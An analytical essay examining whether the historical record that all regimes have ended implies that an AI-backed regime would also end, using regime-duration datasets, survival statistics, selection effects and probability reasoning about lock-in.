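# The argument that every regime so far has ended, and whether AI breaks it

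## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

The historical induction is the argument that, because every past regime has ended, a regime backed by artificial intelligence would end too. People usually raise it against the fear that whoever controlled AI might never lose power, because AI could watch a whole population, do the work of soldiers and police, and go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Even people who take this fear seriously tend to accept that past regimes have all ended. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists "stable totalitarianism" among the world's pressing problems, but concedes that totalitarian regimes have always eventually succumbed to outside forces, resistance at home or a gradual change in values.

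Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Every past regime has ended.
2. An AI-backed regime would be like past regimes in the respects that matter.
3. So an AI-backed regime will end.

The first premise is ambiguous. It is false if it covers every regime that has ever existed, since North Korea's ruling family has held power for more than three-quarters of a century and plenty of other regimes are in office today. If "past" just means "already over", the premise is true by definition and uninformative. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and most of the real disagreement is about it.

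A less obvious defect of the conclusion is that it has no time limit. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that hold to a fixed set of goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Even they expect such an institution to end eventually, when usable resources run out or a stronger alien civilisation stops it first. So they already accept step 3, read literally. No evidence could count against step 3 either, because a regime that had lasted ten thousand years might still fall the year after. To make the claim testable, the sceptic has to add a time limit, for instance by saying that an AI-backed regime would probably end within 1,000 years.

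### What ends, and how soon

"Ended" can refer to a ruler's personal rule, a regime or a state, and these can last for very different lengths of time, as twentieth-century Russia shows. Stalin's personal rule ended with his death in 1953, after 25 to 30 years, depending on when one thinks he had beaten his rivals. The regime, meaning the rules and the group by which a state is ruled, outlived him. The Communist Party held power for 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. The state is the political unit itself, whoever rules it. The Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, but Russia, already several centuries old, carried on under new rules, as it had after the tsars.

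A regime can also change its character without losing power. The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treats Maoist totalitarianism as finished, since Deng Xiaoping loosened the economy and let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976. But the Chinese Communist Party never lost power. China therefore supports the induction if we count the ends of totalitarian rule, but is a case that has not ended if we count the ends of regimes. Either count is defensible, as long as the premise and the conclusion use the same one.

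"Permanent" also needs a testable definition. Finnveden and colleagues call an institution "very stable" if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Permanent rule can similarly be defined as rule with a high probability of lasting for a very long time, and 1,000 years is a workable threshold. Caplan used that length when he estimated the probability of a world totalitarian government, in a passage he reprinted on Econlib (2008). A regime that met the threshold today would have been in power since 1026, forty years before the Norman conquest of England.

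By "probability", Finnveden and colleagues mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict things like the weather. Believing that a regime is 50% likely to be of the very stable kind is therefore different from believing that it has a 50% chance of surviving. The first belief reflects doubt about what sort of regime it is, while the second can be held by someone who knows exactly what sort it is.

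The annual risk of ending, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that a regime that has lasted until now will end within the next year. Small differences in this risk have large effects over long periods. If it stays at 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1% a year the chance is about 37%, and at 0.01% it is about 90%. Someone who fears permanent rule therefore has to believe only that the annual risk could drop to something like one in ten thousand and stay there, not that it could reach zero.

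Lock-in is a wider idea, and its definition varies. The philosopher Toby Ord says key aspects of civilisation are locked in when they are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that whether something is locked in then depends on whose abilities one has in mind, which is awkward if the people or machines in charge were designed not to want certain changes. Formation Research, a project that studies lock-in, calls any feature of the world locked in if it stays stable for a long time, a definition broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. Finnveden and colleagues offer the most useful definition for judging forecasts. They define lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before. Human extinction would therefore count even though it involves no ruler, while permanent rule over one middling country might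 not.

### From Hitler to the inherent-or-accidental question

The argument predates the computer. In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published *Power*, a study of politics written while Hitler and Stalin were both in office. George Orwell (1939), in *Review of Russell's Power*, liked much of the book but thought it offered little on the dictators except a pious hope. According to Orwell, Russell argued that all tyrannies had collapsed sooner or later, and that there was no reason to suppose Hitler more permanent than the others.

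Orwell did not dispute that past regimes had ended, but he doubted that the pattern had to continue. Russell had argued that organised lying cuts a dictator's followers off from reality, and so puts them at a disadvantage against people who know the facts. Orwell answered that a ruling caste might deceive its followers without deceiving itself, and he pointed to radio and state-controlled education as reasons to worry. The present dispute is roughly the same, with AI in place of radio.

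Hitler was dead six years later, so Russell's forecast was right, but it is less clear that his reason was. It took a world war to remove the Nazis, and Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have stayed dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy.

Seven years after the review, Orwell seemed to have changed his mind. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), he criticized an American theorist who expected a few great super-states, each with an aristocracy of talent ruling a mass of semi-slaves. During the war, Burnham had predicted that Germany was bound to win and that it would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain. Orwell noticed that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening as he wrote would continue. Orwell concluded that the everlasting slave empire would never come about or, if it did, would not endure, "because slavery is no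 longer a stable basis for human society".

That is a claim about causes, though Orwell argues for it rather briefly. His best support is that rulers who can ignore public opinion make gigantic mistakes, such as invading the Soviet Union while Britain was unbeaten and America was preparing to fight. He doesn't rest his case on a tally of fallen empires, and he mocks that kind of reasoning. Burnham held that a society of free and equal people had never existed and so never could, and Orwell replied that the same argument would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. It would also rule out permanent tyranny. The two texts are therefore more consistent than they first appear, since in both Orwell asks what keeps a regime in power and whether it will continue to do so. He also predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish, which took 45 years and happened without the atomic war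 he thought Soviet policy was heading for.

Caplan put the question most sharply when he asked, in an Econlib post (2005) written while he was working on his chapter, whether the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If they were inherent, there is little danger of a lasting one, but if they were accidental, later rulers could study the failures and avoid them. Caplan admits that there are very few cases, and that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one. He still leans towards accident, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He infers that new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to the system, rather than that it simply stopped working.

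This is reasonable as far as it goes, but another part of Caplan's own account describes a built-in weakness rather than bad luck. A totalitarian state with freer and richer neighbours can shut them out and fall behind, or let their influence in and watch its own officials lose faith. This weakness depends on having such neighbours, and Caplan thinks it would largely vanish under a single world government. The endings therefore don't fit neatly into "inherent" or "accidental", and one has to ask which conditions produced them and whether those conditions would still hold.

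### Why a perfect record can mislead

Russell gave the standard illustration of this point a quarter of a century before *Power*, in "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A keeper feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The chicken's record of being fed was accurate and had no exceptions, but the chicken did not know why it was fed. The keeper's reasons for feeding it were also his reasons for killing it, so the feeding was always going to end.

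Russell's other example in the chapter fits regimes more closely. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" is a good rule, but balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions. The laws of motion and gravity have no exception here, because they explain both why most things fall and why aeroplanes do not. "Regimes end" looks like the same kind of rule as the one about falling bodies. It depends on more basic facts, such as that rulers die, soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, and neighbours invade. If AI removed enough of these causes, a regime could last a very long time without breaking any deeper regularity of politics. If it removed few of them, regimes would keep ending for the same reasons as before.

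The count still has some value. Russell insists that a probability is always relative to the data one has. A man who has seen only white swans may reason soundly that all swans are probably white. If he later learns that colour varies a great deal within many animal species, he has new data, but his earlier reasoning was still sound. Similarly, the record of fallen regimes supports a forecast for a new regime about which one knows nothing special, and one then has to adjust that forecast for whatever one learns about AI.

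The chicken example is also a problem for those who fear permanent rule. A dictator who has been secure for thirty years has an unbroken record too, and he may not know what it depends on either. The sceptic can fairly point out that regimes kept ending after the arrival of writing, gunpowder, the printing press and the radio that troubled Orwell, and that in each case somebody could have said that the conditions had changed. The best answer is that none of those inventions could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders, whereas AGI by definition could. The main question for premise 2 is whether that difference is large enough, and neither the length of history nor the newness of AI is enough to answer it.

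### Feasible, likely, lasting

Arguments about permanent rule often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One is whether such rule is feasible, meaning whether anyone with the technology could build a lasting regime if they spent enough on it. Finnveden and colleagues write almost entirely about this question. Their strongest claim is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They say they are not estimating how likely this is.

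How likely such a regime is to arise is a separate question. Somebody has to want it and then win a commanding position against everyone who does not. 80,000 Hours breaks this path into steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. It gives a low overall estimate partly because so many unlikely steps are needed.

Another question is whether the regime would last once in place. The argument that every regime so far has ended bears on this question but hardly at all on the other two. A sceptic may well be right to doubt that anyone could conquer the world, but that doubt is no reason to think a successful conqueror would fall.

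Whether a regime could last forever is a separate question from how long most AI-backed regimes would last. Finnveden and colleagues write that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible, and they describe how each of four sources of instability might lose its force. This is a fair reply to the claim that permanent rule is impossible, but it does little against the view that permanent rule is possible and that most AI-backed regimes would still be hastily and badly built and end within two centuries. Finnveden and colleagues answer this second view by arguing that a dominant regime need not be very stable at the start, because it could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for a few hundred years more. If they are right, a regime's early annual risk of ending is a poor guide to its later risk, though the regime still has to survive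 its early years.

A careful judge would start with how long past and present regimes have lasted, and bring in AI only afterwards. From this record, which should include regimes still in power, the judge can work out the annual risk of ending and the chance of reaching 1,000 years, and can see how much the answer changes when the comparison is with modern one-party states rather than ancient kingdoms. The judge would then sort past endings by cause, ask whether AI would remove each cause, and estimate the remaining risk, including any new ways of falling that AI itself might bring. The record has to come first because it is as easy to imagine an invincible AI-backed regime as one with a fatal flaw, and without a figure from the record there is nothing to check either picture against.

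## Counting past regimes, including those that have not ended

How long past regimes lasted depends heavily on what one counts as a regime, as Iran shows. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, divide Iranian history from 1925 to 2010 into two regimes: the monarchy of the shahs, which fell in 1979, and the Islamic Republic. Four men ruled in that time, two under each regime. The whole period can also be counted as one stretch of autocracy, since no democratic government came in between. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count five regimes in roughly the same years. They treat the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 as endings, and they count the eleven weeks between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Estimates of how long autocratic rule lasts in Iran can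 therefore range from eleven weeks to 85 years, even when all the dates are correct.

### Rulers, regimes and states

Rulers turn over fastest. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of the people who actually held power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. It lists Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic even for the years around 1940 when somebody else was president. The mean time in office is 1,523 days, or a little over four years, but the median is only 729 days, because a few very long tenures pull the mean up. The longest-serving 5% of leaders stayed for more than 16 years, while the shortest-serving 5% lasted less than three weeks. Version 4.1 of *Archigos*, which runs to the end of 2015, has 3,409 entries according to RDocumentation, a catalogue of statistical software.

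These figures mix dictators with prime ministers and term-limited presidents, so we can learn little from them about autocrats in particular. Geddes and colleagues used the same leader data to look at autocracies alone, and found that dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. Chinese emperors lasted longer. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE had a half-life of ten years, meaning that half of those on the throne at any moment would be off it a decade later.

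Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. These regimes lasted roughly 14 years on average, about twice as long as individual autocrats. When a dictator fell, the regime fell with him only about 45% of the time. Geddes and colleagues estimate that treating each dictator's fall as the end of a regime therefore underestimates the durability of autocracies by about 50%. Counting a regime as over only when the country becomes democratic overestimates it by about 100%, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

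Djuve and colleagues have a much broader list, with more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities from 1789 to 2016, including democracies and colonies. The journal version by Knutsen, Djuve and Wig (2020) has more than 2,000. They also record an ending after a smaller change. In the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes. Some of the additional endings are coups that most people would recognise as a change of regime. Others are reforms, such as extending the vote from men to all adults in a country with contested elections. A sceptic who says that an AI-backed dictatorship would end presumably does not mean a reform of this kind.

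Regimes vary too much in kind for a single average to mean much. In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig put the average Bolivian regime since 1825 at four and a half years, while the Sultanate of Oman has survived for centuries without a major interruption. The rate at which regimes end has also varied a good deal over time. From 1880 to the First World War, 1% to 5% of existing regimes broke down each year, but Djuve and colleagues put the share at about 20% in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe.

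Studies of the premodern world give much longer durations, partly because they count larger units. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found a mean of about 220 years for a sample of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found a mean of 298 years and a median of 210 for 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied states in general and found that the risk of ending rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. Arbesman and Ciliberti found no such effect of age, and this disagreement matters a lot for forecasts.

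The premodern data mix the lifespans of states with the lifespans of regimes. Scheffer and colleagues drew on the MOROS dataset. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that an end date may mark a full collapse, a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or just a change of dynasty in China. The state continued in both the Roman and Chinese examples. Ciliberti's data are inconsistent in a different way, since the Roman and Byzantine empires each appear as one entity lasting just over a millennium, while every Chinese dynasty appears as a separate empire. A consistent rule would either split Rome into several entries or make China one of the longest entries in the table.

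| Unit | Source | Sample and period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Goemans and colleagues | Leaders of 188 countries, 1875–2004 | Mean 4.2 years, median 2 |
| Autocratic regimes | Geddes and colleagues | 280 regimes, 1946–2010 | Mean about 14 years |
| Regimes of every kind | Djuve and colleagues | Over 1,900 regimes, 1789–2016 | From weeks to centuries |
| Ancient empires | Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE–600 CE | Mean about 220 years |
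| Empires | Ciliberti | 168 empires, past 5,000 years | Mean 298 years, median 210 |
| Premodern states | Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states, 2000 BCE–1800 CE | Risk rises for 200 years, then levels off |

The typical duration varies by a factor of about seventy depending on the unit counted. Because the fear is of a permanent regime, the regime figures are the natural place to start. Using the tenure of dictators instead makes the record look too favourable to sceptics. Using the age of China or Egypt is the opposite mistake, because those states have been through many regimes.

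### Japan, the papacy and Venice

Some institutions seem to have passed the 1,000-year test or come close, but whether they did depends on what counts as an ending. Geddes and colleagues give some of the clearest rules. An autocratic regime ends when the opposition wins a competitive election and takes office, when the government is removed by force and replaced by one with different rules, or when the ruling group itself changes the basic rules so that a different group supplies the leaders or makes policy.

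One family has supplied Japan's emperors since at least the sixth century, but for most of that time the emperors did not govern. Military rulers, the shoguns, held power for most of the seven centuries before the 1860s, and the 1947 constitution gives the emperor no powers of government. Under the rules above, Japan has therefore had many regimes under one imperial house. Djuve and colleagues count six since 1789 alone, beginning with the Tokugawa shoguns. The imperial house shows that a hereditary office can last 1,500 years, but the fears about AI concern rulers who hold power.

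The papacy is harder to classify. Popes governed a large part of central Italy from 756 until Italian troops took Rome in 1870, apart from interruptions under the French Republic and Napoleon and a brief republic in 1849. They have governed again since 1929, though only over Vatican City. Papal rule has ended several times if losing territory ends a regime. But cardinals have had the leading role in electing popes since 1059, so if a regime lasts as long as the same group chooses its leader, this one has lasted 967 years and continues today. It has outlasted well over a hundred rulers, almost all of them elected when old. However, popes had only a loose hold on their lands for much of the Middle Ages, and for 59 years they had no state to govern. Kemp left the Papal States out of MOROS, as one of 30 polities whose statehood was doubtful or whose dates were too uncertain.

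The Venetian republic ended in 1797, when Napoleon forced it to dissolve itself. Tradition dates its first doge to 697, which would make it 1,100 years old. Ciliberti puts it among the five longest-lived entries in his data, at just over a millennium. But in 1297 the Great Council, from which Venice drew its officials, closed its membership to most new families. This changed the group that leaders could come from, so it would count as the start of a new regime under the rules of Geddes and colleagues. By that count, the oligarchy Napoleon removed had lasted 500 years, which is long for a regime but only half the 1,000-year threshold.

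So none of the three is a clear example of one regime governing one state for 1,000 years. This supports the sceptic, and "no regime has clearly lasted 1,000 years" is a more informative premise than "every past regime has ended". But the borderline cases fail partly because of definitions that other scholars would choose differently. Venice and Elam, an ancient state in what is now Iran, are both among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, and Kemp excluded both from MOROS. Also, only a regime that began before 1026 has had time to last 1,000 years. A regime founded in 1946 cannot reach that age until 2946, so the fact that it hasn't yet is not evidence that it won't. The number of regimes that had a real chance to reach 1,000 years and missed is therefore much smaller than the number of regimes in history.

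### Why finished cases are not enough

The paper by Djuve and colleagues opens with the sentence "All political regimes eventually die", but its chart of how regimes ended includes a category labelled "Still exists". A regime in that category is an unfinished case, which statisticians call a censored observation. The data give only its age so far, which is the minimum its final age can be. Like the sceptic's first premise, the opening sentence is true by definition of the regimes that have ended and is a prediction about the rest.

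A list of completed regimes can never include a permanent one. If a permanent regime had started in 1950, it would be unfinished today and still unfinished in 2950. The list would therefore have a 100% rate of ending whether permanent regimes were impossible, rare or fairly common, so that rate cannot help to decide between these possibilities.

A small invented example shows how much the ages of regimes that have not ended can help. Suppose there have been ten regimes. Six ended, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 years. The other four are still in power after 20, 30, 50 and 80 years.

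An estimate of how often regimes end should include the years survived by regimes still in power, because leaving them out overstates the risk. The six regimes that ended lasted 120 years in total, an average of 20 years each, which suggests an annual risk of ending of 1 in 20, or 5%. But that estimate does not count the 180 years that the four regimes still in power have survived between them.

A better estimate divides the number of endings by all the years in which an ending could have been observed. There were six endings in 120 + 180 = 300 years, which gives an annual risk of 2%. If the risk is the same every year, the mean lifespan is 50 years, two and a half times the first estimate. Averaging the ages of all ten regimes gives 30 years, which is still too low because it treats the four survivors as if they had fallen today.

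Dividing endings by years survived gives the annual risk that makes the record most probable. If the annual risk is a constant *h*, the probability of the whole record is proportional to *h*⁶ × e^(−300*h*), where the first factor reflects the six endings and the second reflects the 300 years of survival. This probability is highest when 6/*h* = 300, so *h* is 0.02. Unfinished cases contribute only to the second factor, so including them always lowers the estimated risk. Counting only finished cases therefore always errs in the sceptic's favour.

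The Kaplan–Meier method can check how much the answer depends on assuming constant risk. It calculates, for each age at which a regime ended, what share of the regimes still under observation ended then. Of the ten regimes, one ended at age 5, one at 10, one at 15 and one at 20, which leaves 60% surviving. At age 30, one of the five regimes still under observation ended, so the share surviving falls to four-fifths of 60%, or 48%. At 40, one of the remaining three ended, and the share falls to 32%. By this estimate, half of all regimes would be gone by year 30, compared with about year 35 under a constant 2% risk, so the two methods roughly agree over this range. Beyond age 40, the record contains only two regimes and no endings, which is consistent with either a steady 2% risk or a risk that drops to almost nothing once a regime is old. There are hardly any data about the oldest regimes,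 which matter most for permanent rule.

A regime that was still in power when the data ended was not necessarily strong. QoG's *Autocratic Regime Data*, the University of Gothenburg's guide to the dataset of Geddes and colleagues, gives a separate code to regimes that were still in power on 31 December 2010. Tunisia's was one of them, and its ruler, Zine Ben Ali, fled the country two weeks later. If the data had run for another month, the regime would have been counted as ended. The method can handle such cases because it assumes only that the regime lasted until the cut-off date.

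The premodern data do not allow the same correction. According to a summary on the website Resilience, Scheffer and colleagues studied premodern societies because measuring how long a state lasted requires knowing that it ended. This is a sensible way to get complete lifespans, but it excludes any state that was founded in the Middle Ages and still exists. There are few such states, so the effect on the average is probably small. However, the rule would have excluded any state that had come close to permanence.

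### Which regimes get into the record

A count that includes unfinished cases can still be wrong if it leaves some regimes out. Short-lived ones are the most likely to be missing, because they had little time to mint coins, put up buildings or appear in anyone's chronicle. Djuve and colleagues had this problem even with the twentieth century. A second researcher who reviewed Bolivia independently missed two coups in the 1930s that the first had found in only one source. Missing a coup removes an ending and joins two short regimes into one longer one. Their checks suggest that the problem is not too large overall, but they expect it to be worse for small countries in the early years. It must be far worse for the ancient world.

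Missing a short regime removes an ending from the count but hardly any years, so it can lower the estimated risk substantially. If the invented record above had missed ten regimes that lasted one year each, the true count would be 16 endings in 310 years, and the annual risk would be 5.2% instead of 2%. This selection effect makes regimes look more durable than they were, which favours the argument of those who fear permanent rule. The missing cases are crucial for estimating the prospects of a regime that still has to survive a dangerous first few years, but they matter much less for one that has already been secure for fifty years.

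Fame also lengthens the average lifespan in the datasets. Scholars have written far more about Rome than about kingdoms that lasted a generation, and the datasets draw on that scholarship. Ciliberti's data came from specialist books, historical atlases and online encyclopedias, and Kemp's came partly from a four-volume encyclopedia of empires. The average empire in Ciliberti's data started at about two-thirds of its maximum size, and his model suggests that it had begun growing about a generation earlier. This suggests that polities tend to enter the list only after they have succeeded, so would-be empires that failed in their first thirty years are mostly missing. Some scholarly choices shorten the average instead, such as splitting China into dynasties or leaving out long-lived polities whose dates are uncertain, as Kemp did with Elam.

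A dataset's start date can also bias it towards long-lived regimes. Djuve and colleagues start with the regime in power in each polity on 1 January 1789 and trace it back to its origin. Tokugawa rule in Japan goes back to 1615 and Spanish rule in Peru to 1543. Regimes that began in the same years but collapsed before 1789 do not appear. Other things being equal, a regime that lasts 200 years is a hundred times as likely to be in power on any chosen date as one that lasts two. Averaging full lifespans would therefore give too much weight to survivors such as the Tokugawa. Counting only the years under observation corrects this, because the Tokugawa then contribute the 79 years from 1789 to their fall in 1868 rather than all 253. The same bias affects anyone who judges how long dictatorships last by looking at those in power today.

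### Would anyone be free to ask?

The last selection effect comes from who is able to do the counting. If a permanent regime had taken over the whole world in 1300, perhaps nobody today would be free to discuss whether regimes can be permanent. People who are free to discuss it would then always find a history without such a regime, however likely one had been.

This argument borrows from work on extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have wiped them out, or prevented them from evolving, because no one is around to record the worst cases. The "shadow" is the part of the record that observers cannot see for this reason. Suppose there are 100 planets like the Earth, and giant asteroids hit 50 of them. Intelligent life appears on all 50 of the other planets but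 on only five of those hit. Of the 55 planets with inhabitants to study the past, five, or 9%, have evidence of an impact, although the true rate was 50%. If a catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*, the share of observers who find it in their past is *PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*). This share approaches zero as *Q* does, for any *P* below 1.

To apply this to regimes, let *P* be the probability that a permanent world regime would have arisen by now, and *Q* the probability that people under it could still investigate the question freely. If *Q* is close to zero, free investigators can learn almost nothing about *P* from the absence of such a regime in their past. So we should not infer that a permanent world government is unlikely from the fact that none has arisen in 5,000 years of states.

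The analogy is weaker than it looks, however, because a tyranny leaves people alive. Extinction by asteroid would leave no observers, but a world regime would have billions. If permanent world regimes arose in 99 out of 100 possible histories, most people would live under one, and we should be surprised to find ourselves outside. On this view, our freedom is some evidence that such regimes are not so common. The anthropic shadow applies only if we treat our freedom to ask the question as given, as we must treat being alive. It is not obvious that we should, since scholars might be free to ask it under a truly secure regime too.

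The shadow also covers only regimes that rule everyone. A permanent regime in ancient Egypt or medieval Java would have left plenty of foreigners free to write about it, and we would almost certainly know of it today. The lack of any clear example among thousands of local regimes is therefore real evidence, subject to the problems with the record already described. For most of history nobody had the means to govern the planet, so *P* was probably tiny and the shadow could have hidden little. Observer selection is a good reason not to take comfort from the absence of a past world regime, but it gives hardly any reason to adjust the annual risk of ending estimated from regimes that had neighbours.

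## Turning the count into a probability

Suppose a historian lists 300 regimes, all of which have ended. Two standard statistical methods for events that have not happened yet can turn this list into an estimate of the probability that a regime is permanent. Both estimates are small and misleading here.

The older method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen next time. None of the 300 regimes was permanent, so the probability that the next one will be is 1/302, or about 0.33%. The formula comes from treating every long-run rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before seeing any data. At a rate of *p*, the probability of 300 misses in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the average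 rate, weighted by that probability, is 1/302.

The "rule of three" gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. For (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ to be at least 5%, *p* can be no higher than about 1%, and 3/*n* approximates this limit well when *n* is above 30. Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations, as a reminder that deaths could still occur.

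A similar argument from zero appears in the debate about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that "no previous totalitarian state has even come close" to lasting domination, but argues that new technology may change this.

### Why the 300 cases are not trials

Laplace's figure is less neutral than it looks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that statisticians have several supposedly neutral starting assumptions, which give very different answers when the count is zero. For 300 misses, Laplace's assumption gives 1/302, a common alternative gives 1/602, and another gives zero. Laplace's assumption also implies a 50% chance, before looking at any history, that more than half of all regimes are permanent, which hardly anyone believes.

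A worse problem is that both rules treat each of the 300 regimes as a trial that could have gone either way. But a list of ended regimes would contain no permanent ones however common those were, so it gives us no reason to change our estimate of *p*. Someone who started from Laplace's assumption, with an estimate of 1/2, should still be at 1/2 after reading all 300 cases, even though that is a silly forecast.

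Adding the regimes still in power is of limited help, because any of them may yet fall, so we can never confirm that one is permanent. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who may have been cured. Their "cure models" assume that some share *c* of patients will never relapse, so the share still well at time *t* is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) is the share of the other patients who have not relapsed by then. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody directly observes which patients are cured. Researchers can estimate *c* only if they follow patients for long enough that nearly all of those who are going to relapse have done so. In the paper's example, a leukaemia trial, follow-up lasted about seven years and ended with more than a year without any relapse or death.

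We have not watched modern regimes for nearly that long, relative to their lifespans. Suppose that 5% of autocracies are permanent and the rest have a 2% annual risk of ending, the rate in the invented record of ten regimes with six endings in 300 years of rule. After 64 years, the length of Geddes and colleagues' data, 27% of the ordinary regimes would still be in power, and they would make up 84% of all survivors. It would take about 290 years for ordinary regimes to fall below 5% of the survivors, and only then would survival start to be good evidence of permanence.

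### How many lasted *T* years?

Nobody can observe that a regime is permanent, but we can measure what share of the regimes founded at least *T* years ago lasted at least *T* years. If *T* is 100, this covers regimes that began in 1926 or earlier, each of which has either lasted 100 years or ended sooner. A regime still in power today counts as a success, as does one that lasted 150 years and then fell.

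This count should include only regimes that began at least a century ago. A dictatorship that began in 1990 and fell in 1995 failed to last a century, but one that began in 1990 and is still in power cannot yet be counted as a success, so including recent regimes would add failures and no successes. Suppose that 100 regimes began by 1926 and ten of them lasted a century, and that 200 more have begun since, of which 120 have already fallen. The correct share is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Adding the 120 recent failures would reduce it to 10 out of 220, or 4.5%.

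If *T* is 1,000, the question covers only regimes founded by 1026. Suppose a historian found 300 of these and none had lasted 1,000 years. Laplace's 1/302 and the 1% bound would then be reasonable summaries, subject to the doubts about starting assumptions, because each regime had time to reach 1,000 years. But they would describe ancient and early medieval regimes, and the records from those times leave out many short-lived ones. The evidence for *T* = 50 or *T* = 100 is much better, but extending it to 1,000 years requires an assumption about how a regime's risk of ending changes with age.

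### If the risk never changes

The simplest assumption is that a regime's annual risk of ending stays constant. If that risk is *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*) to the power of *T*. At 2% a year, about 13% of regimes would last a century. The chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in a billion.

Conversely, for a regime to have probability *q* of lasting 1,000 years, its annual risk of ending must be 1 − *q*^(1/1,000).

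| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Annual risk required | Reduction from 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a billion | 2% | None |
| 1% | 0.46% | About 4 times lower |
| 10% | 0.23% | About 9 times lower |
| 50% | 0.07% | About 29 times lower |
| 90% | 0.01% | About 190 times lower |

If AI removed three-quarters of the risk that a regime ends, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 2 in a billion to about 0.7%. This would erase most of the sceptic's margin, but those who fear permanent rule need a much larger reduction in risk. A regime would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if AI removed more than 96% of the old risk and kept it away for the whole period.

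The figure of 2 in a billion also assumes that we know the risk is exactly 2%. We can't infer that from six endings in 300 years, since a true risk of 1% or 4% could easily produce the same record. Suppose we initially consider a risk between 0.1% and 1% as plausible as one between 1% and 10%, and then update on the six endings. Averaging the chance of survival over all the risks that remain plausible gives (300/1,300)⁶, or about 1 in 6,600. This is about 90,000 times higher than before, even without considering AI. The difference comes almost entirely from the small possibility that the true risk is well below 2%, which would make long survival far more likely. More data would shrink the difference, since the same method gives about 3 in a billion with 600 endings in 30,000 years.

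### If the new regime may be different

No amount of data about past regimes can tell us whether an AI-backed regime would have the same risk as they did. To include this doubt, we can divide our credence, or degree of belief, between two hypotheses. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an AI-backed regime would have the old risk of 2% a year, and gives 1% credence to the hypothesis that AI would reduce the risk to 0.01%. The chance that the regime lasts 1,000 years is then

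0.99 × 0.0000000017 + 0.01 × 0.905 ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9%. Nearly all of this comes from the exception. The hypothesis that the person is 99% sure of contributes less than a millionth of the total.

The historical rate therefore has little effect on the answer. Halving it from 2% to 1% would move the answer only from 0.905% to 0.909%. But changing the person's credence in the exception from 1% to 10% would raise the answer to 9%, and changing it to 0.1% would lower the answer to 0.09%. So the forecast depends almost entirely on that credence, which cannot be estimated from the count of past regimes. None of those regimes had AGI, so their record is equally probable whether or not AGI would reduce the risk.

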